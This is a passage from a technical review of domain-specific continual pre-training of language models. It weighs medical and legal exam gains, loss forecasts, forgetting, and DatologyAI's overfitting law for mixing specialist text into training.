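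The corpus may also have contained few new medical facts. Its passages came from the general text the model had already trained on, and for each of three exams the team kept the half of the passages most similar to the questions. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that a classifier labeled 0.89% of a random sample of German web documents as medical. If English pages are similar, the half most similar to the questions is at most about 2% medical. The reported sizes can't all be right, since the pool had 2 million passages and the finished corpus has 3 million. The model's small number of parameters may still be the limit, but testing that would require training a larger model on the same corpus.

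### Scores that fall before they rise

Somewhat larger models gain from medical CPT, but their test scores can drop at first. In *Efficient Continual Pre-training by Mitigating the Stability Gap*, Guo, Fu and colleagues (2024) continued training models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on medical web text, with a budget of 50 billion tokens. Perplexity on Wikipedia text about medical terms fell steadily. The average score on four medical tests dropped over the first 5 billion tokens, then recovered and ended above its starting point.

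Guo and colleagues argue that a medical test needs both medical knowledge and the general ability to follow a question, and that early CPT damages that ability faster than it adds knowledge. Scores on general tests fell and recovered in the same way, which supports this explanation. A developer who compares loss with score early in the run could therefore see the loss improve while the score drops, and cancel a run that would eventually have raised the score. A hospital with less than 5 billion tokens of text might finish its run when scores are at their lowest.

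Guo and colleagues made the dip smaller by training repeatedly on the best 5 billion tokens instead of once on all 50 billion, and by mixing in general text in roughly the proportions of the original training. This raised the 3-billion-parameter model's average medical score from 36.2% to 40.7% with 40% of the original training budget.

### Exam gains at 7 billion parameters and above

Medical CPT on this scale goes back to 2023, when Meditron's developers continued training Llama 2 models of 7 and 70 billion parameters on 48 billion tokens of medical papers, abstracts and guidelines. Those base models are now several generations old, and the best recent before-and-after comparisons are in German and Japanese.

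For German, Doll and colleagues used the classifier to extract 7.3 million medical documents from a web collection and trained three chat models on them for two passes. They then merged each model with the original chat model, as Siriwardhana and colleagues had done with theirs. For Japanese, Kawakami, Suzuki and Iwasawa (2025), in *Stabilizing Reasoning in Medical LLMs with Continued Pretraining and Reasoning Preference Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-72B on medical texts that included explanations of licensing-exam questions up to 2017, then tested it on the 2018 to 2022 exams.

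| Base model | Test | Before | After CPT | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Four German medical exams | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Four German medical exams | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Four German medical exams | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Japanese licensing exam | 80.2% | 86.7% | |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Four other medical tests in Japanese | 70.5% | 71.0% | |

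The 7-billion-parameter models gained about 6 points. Doll and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen2.5-7B on the same amount of random German web text to measure how much of this gain came from the medical content. That copy scored 61.7%, or 62.9% after merging, so general German text produced roughly half of the gain. The medical text added another 2 to 3 points, with a standard error of about 1.6 on each average. On the largest of the four exams, a German translation of MedQA, the copy trained on random text scored slightly higher than the medical one.

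Half of the gain came from practice in German, so an English-speaking hospital cannot expect that half. The closest English evidence is the perplexity-aware study, where training on random PubMed text raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average score on medical tests by 2 points, mostly because of a gain on one test.

The Japanese results are just as uneven. The licensing-exam score rose by 6.5 points, and scores on the other tests rose by half a point on average. The training text stopped a year before the first test exam, so the test questions did not leak directly. But the model had studied explanations of the same kind of question from the same examiners, which probably helped more than general medical knowledge. Kawakami and colleagues also applied preference training to the base model without CPT, which raised the licensing-exam score to 83.8%, more than half of the 6.5-point gain.

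CPT can also reduce a model's general ability. In a second study, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026), Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues trained eight Qwen chat models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on German medical text. Before merging, Qwen3-4B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 71.2% to 57.9%, and Qwen3-8B's fell from 78.8% to 72.0%. Merging fully restored the smaller model's score and raised the larger model's to 76.2%. Loss forecasts describe the unmerged model, not the merged one that a developer might deploy.

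Baichuan's developers gave up on CPT and trained *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a Chinese medical model, from scratch. In preliminary experiments on well-trained base models, they had found it hard to improve medical ability without losing general ability, especially if the learning rate had already decayed. This fits the finding of Wang and colleagues that fully decayed models adapt less well, but Baichuan's developers give no scores for their experiments.

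In the German results, the gain shrinks as the model grows, from about 6 points at 7 billion parameters to 3 at 24 billion. Stronger models already know more of the exam material and have less room to improve. But Doll and colleagues cite a study of Portuguese legal, medical and accounting text in which the compute advantage of specialized models grew with size.

### What exam questions leave out

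A model can gain 6 points on medical exam questions without improving at reading clinical notes, questioning patients or giving calibrated advice. An exam question states the relevant facts clearly and lists the possible answers, one of which is right. A clinical note has abbreviations, copied passages and gaps, and may leave out the important fact. Patients don't know which of their symptoms matter, so the model has to ask. It also has to sound confident only when it is likely to be right, and send the patient to a doctor otherwise.

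Small changes to the prompt can undo some of the exam gain from CPT. When Kawakami and colleagues told the 72-billion-parameter model to explain its reasoning before answering, its score after CPT fell from 86.7% to 83.4%. Preference training on explanations brought it back to 86.8%. The base model without CPT fell much further, from 80.2% to 71.0%, so CPT still helped when the model had to explain its reasoning. A hospital that wants reasons along with answers should test the model with prompts that ask for both.

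In their first German study, Doll and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, choose the better of two free-text answers to the same medical question. The merged Qwen2.5-7B won 66% of its comparisons with the original. The merged 24-billion-parameter model lost to its original, although its exam average was 3 points higher. Doll and colleagues suspect that the merging method or the training settings were a poor fit for the larger model.

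They also counted errors in 216 answers from each model. After CPT and merging, the 7-billion-parameter models made up fewer facts, left out less and were less overconfident, but they were also wordier. The merged Mistral-7B switched languages unprompted in 207 of its 216 answers, up from 12, which made it unusable for German patients even though its average score on multiple-choice exams had risen by almost 7 points. Qwen2.5-7B did not have this problem.

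The second study followed each model through 18 checkpoints. Judged against the original model's answers, the new answers reached 90% of their total improvement after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, while exam scores took 3.5 billion. With only six models, the difference falls just short of conventional significance (p = 0.06), but other measurements point the same way. Word choice settled after about 1.9 billion tokens, and the judge's ratings of clarity and helpfulness leveled off early while its ratings of factual accuracy kept rising. After a short run of CPT, a model may therefore write like a doctor before its medical knowledge improves much. Average loss probably changes early for the same reason, but Doll and colleagues did not measure it.

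The eight models were also tested on 180 conversations from HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria written by physicians. Only Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-0.6B ended with higher scores than their originals, and these also had the clearest exam gains. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from about 0.155 to 0.18. Four models ended with lower scores, including Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. The sample was small and most of the conversations were machine translations, so a single score means little, but the overall result is far less encouraging than the exam results.

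Real clinical notes are rare in CPT data because of privacy. In *Me-LLaMA*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) continued training Llama 2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters on 129 billion tokens, only a twentieth of which came from clinical notes. After fine-tuning on each task, the 13-billion-parameter model beat Llama 2 of the same size on 10 of 12 datasets, covering tasks such as summarizing text and finding the names of drugs and diseases. On 70 difficult published cases, the chat version of the larger model listed the right diagnosis about as often as GPT-4 and more often than Llama 2. This is good evidence that CPT and instruction tuning together can help with diagnosis, but it doesn't show how much the notes contributed, because the team did not train a version without them.

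### Specialized models and current general models

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) compares 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks, including specialized models and the general ones a hospital could use instead. Its main score, the win rate, summarizes how often a model beats the others across the benchmarks. The table gives win rates on the tests with checkable answers.

| Medical model | Its win rate | General counterpart | A newer or stronger general model |
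|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 4B | 0.378 | Gemma 3 4B: 0.321 | Qwen3 4B Thinking: 0.483 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.502 | Gemma 3 27B: 0.461 | Qwen3 14B Thinking: 0.544 |
| Baichuan-M2 32B | 0.552 | Qwen2.5 32B: 0.500 | Qwen3 30B Thinking: 0.559 |
| Baichuan-M3 235B | 0.598 | Qwen3 235B Thinking: 0.603 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview: 0.663 |

Three of the four medical models beat their general counterparts, but in every row the general model in the last column beats the medical model. In three rows, that general model is the same size or smaller. Unlike Gemma 3, Qwen3's thinking versions work through a problem at length before answering, which helps on these tests. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern on different benchmarks. Medical training improved MedGemma-4B by about 17% over its base model, but Qwen3-8B, with no medical training, had the highest average.

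Medical models did better on open-ended tasks, where other language models graded the answers. Baichuan-M2 had a win rate of 0.476 against 0.413 for Qwen3 30B, and Baichuan-M3 had 0.568 against 0.516 for Qwen3 235B. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 0.639. The Baichuan results support specialization for a hospital that has to run the model on its own machines. However, Warner and colleagues attribute the gains to medical post-training, which a forecast of CPT loss doesn't cover, and none of their comparisons isolates CPT.

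Two further studies compare MedGemma with Gemma on tasks closer to a doctor's work. *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (2026) covers text and images from eight specialties. The 4-billion-parameter MedGemma was more accurate than Gemma in most of them, but the 27-billion-parameter version had no advantage in nephrology, neurology or radiology. In *MedMeta* (2026), the models wrote conclusions for meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. When the models worked from memory, the judges rated MedGemma's conclusions higher. When a search system supplied source material, neither the expert reviewers nor the judging models found a significant difference.

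That is roughly the reverse of the MedLLM result, where CPT seemed to help most with a supplied passage. A 100-million-parameter model may still be learning to read medical text, while a larger general model already reads it well and can gain only facts from CPT. If so, a hospital whose system looks up guidelines and patient records for every question would benefit less from CPT than the exam gains suggest. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025) notes a lack of conclusive evidence that medical models consistently outperform general ones in daily practice.

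### Lower medical loss and better answers

Very few medical studies measure both loss and task scores, and their results differ. Gururangan and colleagues found that lower loss on biomedical papers came with a higher task score. Guo and colleagues saw scores fall and then rise while perplexity improved throughout. Rahman and colleagues halved perplexity but found no measurable gain. In the perplexity-aware study, the ranking by loss did not match the ranking by score.

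The best evidence at 7 billion parameters and above comes from Kawakami and colleagues and both German studies, which report scores but not held-out loss. The loss forecasts for the Chinese medical text behind the mixture law and for the hospital discharge summaries come without scores. So researchers have shown that medical CPT usually raises exam scores by a few points, and that scaling laws can forecast medical loss. They have not shown how many points a forecast drop of, say, 0.05 nats corresponds to, or that such a drop helps at all with clinical notes or conversations.

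A forecast of lower medical loss is a reason to try a training run, but if the forecast shows almost no change, there is fair reason to doubt that the run will teach the model much. Neither forecast can replace testing the model on the hospital's own tasks and comparing it with current general models.

Collecting much of the missing evidence would take no further training. Doll and colleagues saved 144 checkpoints from their eight models and already have exam scores, judged answers and HealthBench scores for each merged version. Measuring the loss of every checkpoint on a fixed set of German clinical text, before and after merging, would show whether the scores follow the loss across model sizes, and at what point in a run they stop doing so.

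## Law: model size, loss and legal tests

The Portuguese study that Doll and colleagues cite is the most direct test of how model size changes the benefit of specialized training. In *The interplay between domain specialization and model size*, Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues (2025) continued training Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on Portuguese web pages. They expected the benefit to shrink with size, because a larger model has room for both general and specialist knowledge, but it did not.

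### Four model sizes and three fields

To build the legal, medical and accounting corpora, the team had GPT-4o score a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for relevance to each field, then trained a small classifier on those scores to sort the rest. The unfiltered pages came to about 58 billion tokens. Keeping pages that scored above 3 for law yielded 8.4 billion tokens. To collect as many for the other fields, the team had to lower the threshold to 1.4 for medicine and 1.0 for accounting, so much of that text probably has little to do with either field.

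Every run covered 58.7 billion tokens, which is one pass over the unfiltered pages or seven passes over a specialist corpus. The general runs therefore also included the legal pages once, as about 14% of the text. In terms of the mixture law, the study compares legal shares of 14% and 100% at the same number of tokens.

The tests were Brazilian professional exams from 2023 and 2024: the bar exam, with 478 questions, and the licensing exams for foreign-trained doctors and for accountants. Perplexity here means 1 divided by the probability that the model gives to the letter of the right answer, averaged over the questions, not the perplexity of legal text. A model that guesses evenly among four options scores 4. Like the loss on correct answers that Brandfonbrener and colleagues used, this measure can improve while accuracy stays the same. If a model gives the right letter a probability of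 0.6 and training raises that to 0.8, perplexity falls from 1.67 to 1.25 but the exam score doesn't change.

At every size and in all three fields, the specialized model had lower perplexity than the general model on the exam for its field. The legal gap showed no clear trend with size. The medical and accounting gaps seemed to widen as model size increased, which Malaquias Junior and colleagues attribute to the scarcity of medical and accounting text in the unfiltered pages.

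The clearest trend with size was in compute. The last two rows follow from the published ratios and the size of the legal corpus.

| Legal exam | 1.5 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens until the specialized model's lowest perplexity | 33.6 billion | 12.6 billion |
| Compute of the general model relative to the specialized one | 1.6 times | 4.3 times |
| Passes over the legal corpus at that point | 4 | 1.5 |
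| Tokens until the general model's lowest perplexity | about 54 billion | about 54 billion |

The general models did best near the end of the run at both sizes, so the trend comes entirely from the specialized models peaking earlier. Malaquias Junior and colleagues interpret this as larger models learning more from each token. Overfitting is another possible explanation. Larger models memorize repeated text sooner, and the 14-billion-parameter model stopped improving after one and a half passes through the data. With more legal text it might have kept improving, which would make the ratio of 4.3 smaller.

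The evidence on forgetting comes from 4,688 English questions on school and college subjects, where the specialized legal models outperformed the general ones as size increased. However, the team compared each model at its best checkpoint for the legal exam, and at 14 billion parameters the specialized model had trained on less than a quarter as many tokens as the general one by that checkpoint. The result shows that stopping early protects general ability, but not that legal text causes less forgetting per token, or what seven full passes would do. The general models did better on Portuguese exams in other subjects, so the filter had not simply picked out better-written pages.

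### Forecasts from four points

Malaquias Junior and colleagues draw a power law through four points for each kind of training, with model size as the only variable, but do not formalize a scaling law. Between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, the curves support a modest forecast that, on this corpus, a filtered run will beat an unfiltered run of the same length on these exams. The curves have no term for the amount of legal text or the mixture ratio, so they can't be used to predict the gain for a firm that has 1 billion tokens, or for one that mixes in 20% general text.

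The fits extrapolate poorly to larger models. Two of the fitted curves for the medical and accounting exams reach a perplexity of 1, which means complete certainty about every right answer, at about 2 trillion and 48 trillion parameters. Beyond those sizes they fall below 1, which is impossible. A usable formula would need a floor, like E in the Chinchilla formula, but four points over one order of magnitude are too few to estimate it. Extrapolating the compute ratio is also unreliable. A power law through the two published ratios gives about 9 at 70 billion parameters, so a model of that size would do best after only 6 billion tokens, less than one pass through the legal corpus.

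Adding smaller models would not help either, because those below 1.5 billion parameters did no better than guessing. Que and colleagues, by contrast, reported legal losses for models of up to 14 billion parameters but no legal test scores.

### SaulLM: 500 billion tokens of legal text

The first very large case of legal CPT came a year earlier, in *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (Colombo, Pires and colleagues, 2024), which started from two Mixtral mixture-of-experts models. The legal corpus is over 540 billion tokens according to the abstract, but the listed sources add up to about 520 billion. Web pages on legal subjects make up 400 billion tokens of this, and most of the rest is English text from court opinions, statutes, contracts and company filings.

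Training had three stages:

1. CPT on the legal corpus, with 2% general text to limit forgetting and 5% mathematics to preserve reasoning. The mix also included collections of instructions with answers. In a final phase with a falling learning rate, the team added LawInstruct, a set of legal tasks with answers.
2. Instruction tuning on about a million general examples, plus legal conversations that Mixtral models had written.
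3. Preference training on pairs of answers to general and legal questions, with a Mixtral model choosing the better legal answer.

The test was LegalBench-Instruct, a version of the mostly American LegalBench tasks with cleaner prompts. Both SaulLM models beat the Mixtral chat models they were compared with, as well as the versions of GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B available in May 2024. The larger SaulLM usually beat the smaller one.

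| Type of task | Share of tasks on which the 141-billion model did at least as well |
|---|---|
| Spotting the legal issue | 100% |
| Rhetorical understanding | 100% |
| Reaching a conclusion | 81.8% |
| Interpretation | 76.3% |
| Rules | 75.0% |

The larger model thus did worse than the smaller one on about a fifth of the tasks in the last three groups. The two models differed in training data as well as size, since each learned from legal conversations written by a Mixtral model of its own size.

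Colombo and colleagues measured what CPT contributed by giving the plain 54-billion-parameter Mixtral the same instruction and preference training without it. The version with CPT scored about 7% higher both before and after preference training, with gains in all five types of task. The version without CPT still beat Mixtral's own chat model, so the legal examples in the later stages helped by themselves. Preference training improved every task in one type, but only 37.5% and 44.4% of the tasks in two others.

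The 7% probably overstates what raw legal text contributed, because the CPT stage also included LawInstruct and the other collections of worked answers, none of which the comparison model was trained on. There was no such comparison at 141 billion parameters. Training loss was still falling for both models when training ended, so Colombo and colleagues conclude that more CPT could help further. That may be right, but they did not report held-out loss or test intermediate checkpoints to see whether scores rose as loss fell.

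### Legal CPT since 2024

*LegalOne* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of Chinese-language legal models, gives the cleanest separation of the effect of CPT from that of later tuning. The team trained Qwen3 base models of three sizes on about 100 billion tokens, 60% of them legal, and also trained copies without CPT. The table gives scores on JEC-QA, which has questions from China's legal qualification exam, and LexEval, which covers six kinds of legal ability.

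| Test | Parameters | Instruction tuning only | CPT, then instruction tuning | Gain from CPT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEC-QA | 1.7 billion | 26.3 | 39.8 | 13.5 | 41.2 |
| JEC-QA | 4 billion | 46.0 | 53.8 | 7.8 | 55.7 |
| JEC-QA | 8 billion | 52.6 | 56.4 | 3.8 | 62.4 |
| LexEval | 1.7 billion | 44.8 | 57.1 | 12.3 | 60.6 |
| LexEval | 4 billion | 59.7 | 66.1 | 6.4 | 67.6 |
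| LexEval | 8 billion | 63.7 | 68.3 | 4.6 | 71.2 |

The gain from CPT shrinks by more than half between the smallest and the largest model, as it did in the German medical results. At 8 billion parameters, reinforcement learning added more to the JEC-QA score than CPT did. These results don't contradict the Portuguese study, because Malaquias Junior and colleagues compared specialist CPT with general CPT, while Li and colleagues compared CPT with no CPT. A large model may gain little from either specialist or general CPT and still gain more from specialist CPT.

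These gains also reflect more than training on raw text. Li and colleagues put all their instruction-tuning data into the last phase of CPT, so the models with CPT saw those examples more often. The smallest model improved on the legal tests, but its score on school mathematics problems fell from 62.6% to 49.0%. The two larger models' mathematics scores changed by 3 points or less.

Training on more legal text does not guarantee a large gain. In *Continual Pre-Training is (not) What You Need in Domain Adaption*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Taiwanese chat model on 107 billion tokens. Of these, 56 billion were Taiwanese legal text and 41 billion were German, because Taiwan's legal system draws on Germany's. After CPT and instruction tuning, the better of two versions scored 28.6% on four-option questions from the bar and judicial exams, up from 24.9%, which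 is about the level of guessing. The ordinary Llama-3-8B chat model scored 38.8% without any legal training.

The choice of mix can also matter. In *LegalMidm*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran CPT on a Korean model of 11.5 billion parameters, once with legal text alone and once with general text mixed in. After the same instruction tuning, the mixed version did better on most of the legal tasks. Under the mixture law, training on legal text alone should give the lowest legal loss, so a developer who chose the mix by forecast legal loss would probably have picked the worse model. Jang and colleagues did not measure the loss, so the test results conflict with the loss ranking the formula predicts, not with a measured one.

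### Specialist and general models on legal tests

General models now lead LegalBench, the best-known English legal benchmark. On 1 October 2026, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 88.6% and Gemini 4 Argon third with 88.3%. SaulLM's published results are not comparable with these scores because Colombo and colleagues used different prompts and balanced accuracy, which weights each possible answer equally.

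Chinese tests allow a direct comparison of legal models with others. *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on writing the reasoning and ruling for 3,462 real court cases from the facts. Two were legal models. LegalOne has 8 billion parameters, and the developers of *WisdomInterrogatory (LuWen)* (2026) made it by applying CPT to Baichuan-7B, a 2023 model. Scores run from 0 to 1.

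| | WisdomInterrogatory | LegalOne-8B | Qwen3-Max | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal cases, average | 0.367 | 0.776 | 0.772 | 0.801 |
| Civil cases, average | 0.395 | 0.657 | 0.634 | 0.730 |
| Administrative cases, average | 0.334 | 0.572 | 0.624 | 0.677 |
| Cited statutes, criminal | 0.393 | 0.718 | 0.643 | 0.746 |
| Cited statutes, civil | 0.079 | 0.424 | 0.216 | 0.595 |
| Cited statutes, administrative | 0.115 | 0.379 | 0.429 | 0.578 |

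An 8-billion-parameter model that matches Qwen3-Max on criminal and civil cases is a good result for specialist training. It still trails Gemini 3 Pro in every category, by 0.025 on criminal cases and 0.105 on administrative ones. WisdomInterrogatory is far behind all the others, probably because of its old base model. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports the same weakness in specialist models with outdated bases.

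LegalOne looks strongest on the tests its developers chose. On LexEval it scored 71.2, almost level with GPT-5 at 71.8. On *LexRubric* (2026), which grades open-ended answers, it scored 65.1%, while Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.5 scored above 73%. It still beat the other legal models and several general ones. *PoliLegalLM* (2026) describes another legal model that scores close to much larger general models on LexEval but ranks first only on PoliLegal, a benchmark that shares the model's name.

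Domain training seems to help most on tests of one country's statutes. Laitz, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Sabiá-4 Technical Report*, describe a model made by CPT on Portuguese text and Brazilian legal text. Sabiá-4 correctly matched 97.4% of excerpts to the federal laws they came from, against 88.6% for the best general model. On the bar exam's drafting tasks, it scored 7.49 out of 10 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 9.05. On writing like a judge, Sabiá-4 scored 5.08 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 7.79. Sabiá-3.1, the earlier version, scored 77.8% on the statutes and 7.21 on the bar drafting, so nearly all the progress between versions was in recognizing statutes. Laitz and colleagues did not train a version without the legal text, so their results don't show how much of that progress came from CPT.

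A firm that has to keep its documents on its own machines can therefore still gain from legal CPT on a small model with a recent base, but one that can use an outside provider has less reason to try it. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, drafts documents with GPT-6 Astra, a general model, according to OpenAI's *Harvey turns legal context into stronger drafts with GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This is a supplier's customer story, so it isn't evidence of quality, but it shows what a specialist company chose to use.

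### Legal work that average loss misses

Much legal text is formulaic. Li and colleagues sorted 10 billion tokens of it by perplexity under a base model of 0.6 billion parameters, and 3 billion tokens had a perplexity of 5 or less before any legal training. Court documents are the most important ingredient of legal CPT corpora, according to the survey *Large Language Models Meet Legal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and they are full of stock phrases that models learn quickly. LegalMidm's drafts of court complaints suggest that a fluent court style can add little to quality. They overlapped far more with the wording of the reference documents than Llama-3.3-70B's drafts did (67.7 against 53.4), but GPT-4o graded the two almost equally, at 7.42 and 7.39 out of 10.

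The effect of jurisdiction is harder to isolate. The SaulLM models did badly on LexRubric, and LexRubric's developers give the foreign legal system and language as one reason, alongside the models' age. No measurement here separates the legal system from the language, so the rest of this paragraph is argument. SaulLM's corpus contains about 0.5 billion tokens from an Australian legal collection, or 0.1% of the total. The model's average loss on that corpus could fall a long way without the model getting any better at Australian cases, so an Australian firm would have to measure the loss on Australian documents.

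Statutes also change, but old documents still state the earlier law. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of practical legal tasks, found that GPT models cited repealed or outdated statutes, and attributes this to the age of the training text. Average loss can be lower for a model that makes this error. If a legislature extends a filing deadline from two years to three, a model that expects "two" will have the lower loss on held-out judgments from before the change, but it will give clients the wrong deadline. Li and colleagues kept only legal documents from the past five years and favored statutes still in force, though they did not test how much this helped. A firm can at least measure loss on documents dated after its newest training text.

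The best measurements are of citation accuracy. In the civil cases of ChJGBench, Qwen3-Max was the best of the nine models at identifying the disputed issues, scoring 0.826, but it scored only 0.216 on the statutes it cited. Even Gemini 3 Pro scored only 0.595 on citations. The test counts a citation as right only if it matches an article that the court cited, so it may penalize some defensible choices. The link to loss is again an argument rather than a measurement. Article numbers are a tiny share of the tokens, so a large gain on them would barely change the average loss, as with the drug names in the clinical example.

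There is hardly any direct evidence on reasoning over long documents. Colombo and colleagues cut their training documents into pieces of 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 words. In a long contract, a definition near the beginning and the clause that depends on it near the end would have been in different pieces, so CPT could not teach the model to connect them, however far the loss fell. The nearest measurement is from LexRubric, where most strong models scored lower on legal consultations than on exam questions. Consultations include longer and more varied accounts of the facts, but they also differ from exams in other ways, so length may not be the cause. LexEval doesn't provide this evidence either. According to the survey *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), it tests knowledge and reasoning in idealized settings, which rarely resemble a law firm's files.

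## Code, mathematics, chemistry and music

Medical and legal studies rarely measure held-out loss and task scores on the same models. DatologyAI (2026) measured both for chemistry, symbolic music and mathematical proofs in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* and concluded that developers should mix specialist text into training from the beginning instead of saving it for the end. DatologyAI sells data curation, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

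### Specialist text from the start of training

DatologyAI trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on 200 billion tokens, mostly from the general corpus Dolma. Each field had only about 300 million tokens of specialist text, which made up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 2% or 5% of a model's training tokens. At 5%, the model went through the specialist text 33 times. The team then continued training every model on the specialist text alone and kept the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. DatologyAI calls this last stage fine-tuning, but it is CPT, so the study compares ordinary CPT with CPT on a model that has already been trained on the text.

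| | Music | Proofs | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in specialist loss from early mixing | 2.0% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Tokens needed to match 200 billion without early mixing | 114 billion | 128 billion | 143 billion |
| Share of the gap to a 3-billion-parameter model that early mixing closed | 81% | 133% | 23% |
| Size of that gap, as a share of the loss | 2.5% | 1.1% | 3.5% |

The last row is the first row divided by the third. On proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early mixing beat a 3-billion-parameter model that had only CPT. This win is modest, because the larger model's loss on proofs was only about 1.1% lower to begin with. On music and chemistry, the larger model still won.

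Early mixing also reduced forgetting. In the chemistry runs, models with a larger specialist share finished CPT with lower loss on both chemistry and general text, probably because they started closer to the target and had to change less. Mixing 10% or 20% general text into CPT on music slowed overfitting, but models without early exposure never caught up with those that had it.

The gain from early mixing is largest when the general corpus contains little text like the specialist text. DatologyAI tested this by training small models to translate English into Japanese. As it cut the Japanese share of the general text from 10% to 0.1%, the gain rose from about 2% to 5%. Five standard measures of text similarity tracked that change closely, but they gave different answers on which of the three specialist fields was closest to Dolma. Only the loss after ordinary CPT ranked the three gains correctly,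 and a developer must complete the CPT run to measure it.

### The overfitting law

The mixture law assumes that specialist text is plentiful, so under it more training always lowers the loss. With a small collection, the held-out loss falls at first and then rises as the model memorizes the text. DatologyAI's law describes this by adding a rising term to a falling one:

$$L_{\text{test}}(T,\delta) = A\,T^{\,b(\delta)} + C(\delta) + G(\delta)\,T^{\,g(\delta)}$$

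T is the total number of training tokens and δ is the specialist share.

The first two terms give the loss on the specialist text that the model trains on. The exponent b is negative, so this loss keeps falling towards the floor C, which is lower for a larger share.

The last term is the gap between the loss on training text and on held-out text. Its exponent g is positive, so the gap grows with repetition. In the fits, g stayed below 1 for shares up to 10%, so doubling the training length less than doubles the gap.

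Each exponent is a weighted average of a constant for specialist tokens and a constant for general tokens, for example g(δ) = δg_s + (1−δ)g_g. In the gap term the specialist constant is positive and the general one negative, so general text slows the overfitting. The team chose the other two functions after fitting each run separately and plotting how the coefficients changed with the share:

$$G(\delta) = \alpha_1\,\delta^{\alpha_2}e^{\alpha_3\delta}, \qquad C(\delta) = \kappa_0 - \kappa_1\log(\delta+\kappa_2) - \kappa_3\delta$$

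Altogether the law has twelve constants. The held-out loss stops falling when the two slopes cancel, at

$$T^{*} = \left(\frac{-A\,b}{G\,g}\right)^{1/(g-b)}$$

An example with invented constants shows why the best share shrinks as training gets longer. Let A = 1, b = −0.3 and G = 0.0009 at both shares, with T in billions. At a 5% share, C = 0.90 and g = 0.8. At 2%, C = 0.95 and g = 0.6. The specialist collection has 300 million tokens.

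| Total tokens, billions | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% share: passes over the collection | 17 | 33 | 50 | 67 |
| Training loss | 1.151 | 1.104 | 1.081 | 1.066 |
| Gap | 0.036 | 0.062 | 0.086 | 0.109 |
| Held-out loss | **1.187** | **1.166** | 1.167 | 1.174 |
| 2% share: passes over the collection | 7 | 13 | 20 | 27 |
| Training loss | 1.201 | 1.154 | 1.131 | 1.116 |
| Gap | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.033 |
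| Held-out loss | 1.215 | 1.176 | **1.158** | **1.148** |

Training loss with the 5% share starts 0.05 nats lower than with the 2% share, and this advantage never grows. The gap between training and held-out loss does grow with the 5% share, and it cancels the advantage by 300 billion tokens. Held-out loss starts rising at about 240 billion tokens with the 5% share, but would keep falling until about 1,100 billion with the 2% share.

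The real music runs behaved the same way. A 10% music share gave the lowest loss in runs of under 30 billion tokens, 5% was best in the middle range, and 2% was best beyond about 240 billion. A fixed limit on the number of passes can't replace the law, because the limit depends on the share. In CPT on specialist text alone, held-out loss began to rise after about 5 passes. At a 10% share it began to rise between 50 and 70 billion tokens, or 17 to 23 passes, and a 5% share was still among the best after 33 passes.

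DatologyAI tested the law on two forecasts for music. When fitted only to shares of up to 5%, the law predicted the whole curve of the 10% run, including the upturn. To forecast the loss after CPT, DatologyAI fitted a separate power law to the reduction in loss from CPT. Using results up to 120 billion tokens, it predicted that a 2% share would overtake 5% at about 280 billion tokens, close to the 240 billion observed in the pretraining runs.

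These are good results for an unusually hard forecast, but the paper reports no errors in nats, and the fits used runs of 120 to 200 billion tokens, which few developers would consider small pilots. The formula also omits the sizes of the model and the specialist collection, so a firm with 30 million tokens would have to refit it.

With smaller music collections of 3 or 30 million tokens, early mixing helped in runs of 40 billion tokens, but from 120 billion onward the benefit shrank and sometimes became a loss. Even a 0.1% share of a 200-billion-token run repeats a 3-million-token collection 67 times. For the 30-million-token collection, training on general text for 180 billion tokens and then adding 1% music for the last 20 billion, or about 7 passes, worked better. This method is the closest to what an organization could do with a downloaded model, but it still overfitted badly on 3 million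 tokens.

### Gains on MATH and MusicTheoryBench

In models pretrained on 200 billion tokens and then given CPT, early mixing raised accuracy by up to 6 percentage points on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by up to 4 points on MusicTheoryBench, compared with CPT alone. Models with early mixing usually did better on general-chemistry questions too. All three tests were multiple choice with four options, although MATH normally asks for a worked answer.

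For each pretraining budget, the team reported the best score among several CPT runs, which favors lucky runs in both groups. MusicTheoryBench has only a few hundred questions, so a 4-point difference could be mostly chance. The MATH gain is less likely to be chance, but it is large for such a small change in loss. If the loss on proofs was between 1 and 2 nats, a 1.5% fall is 0.015 to 0.03 nats. On the invented curve used earlier to convert loss into an exam score, that would add a point or two. The models with early mixing had also forgotten less general text, which probably helped them understand the questions, and the specialist loss doesn't measure that.

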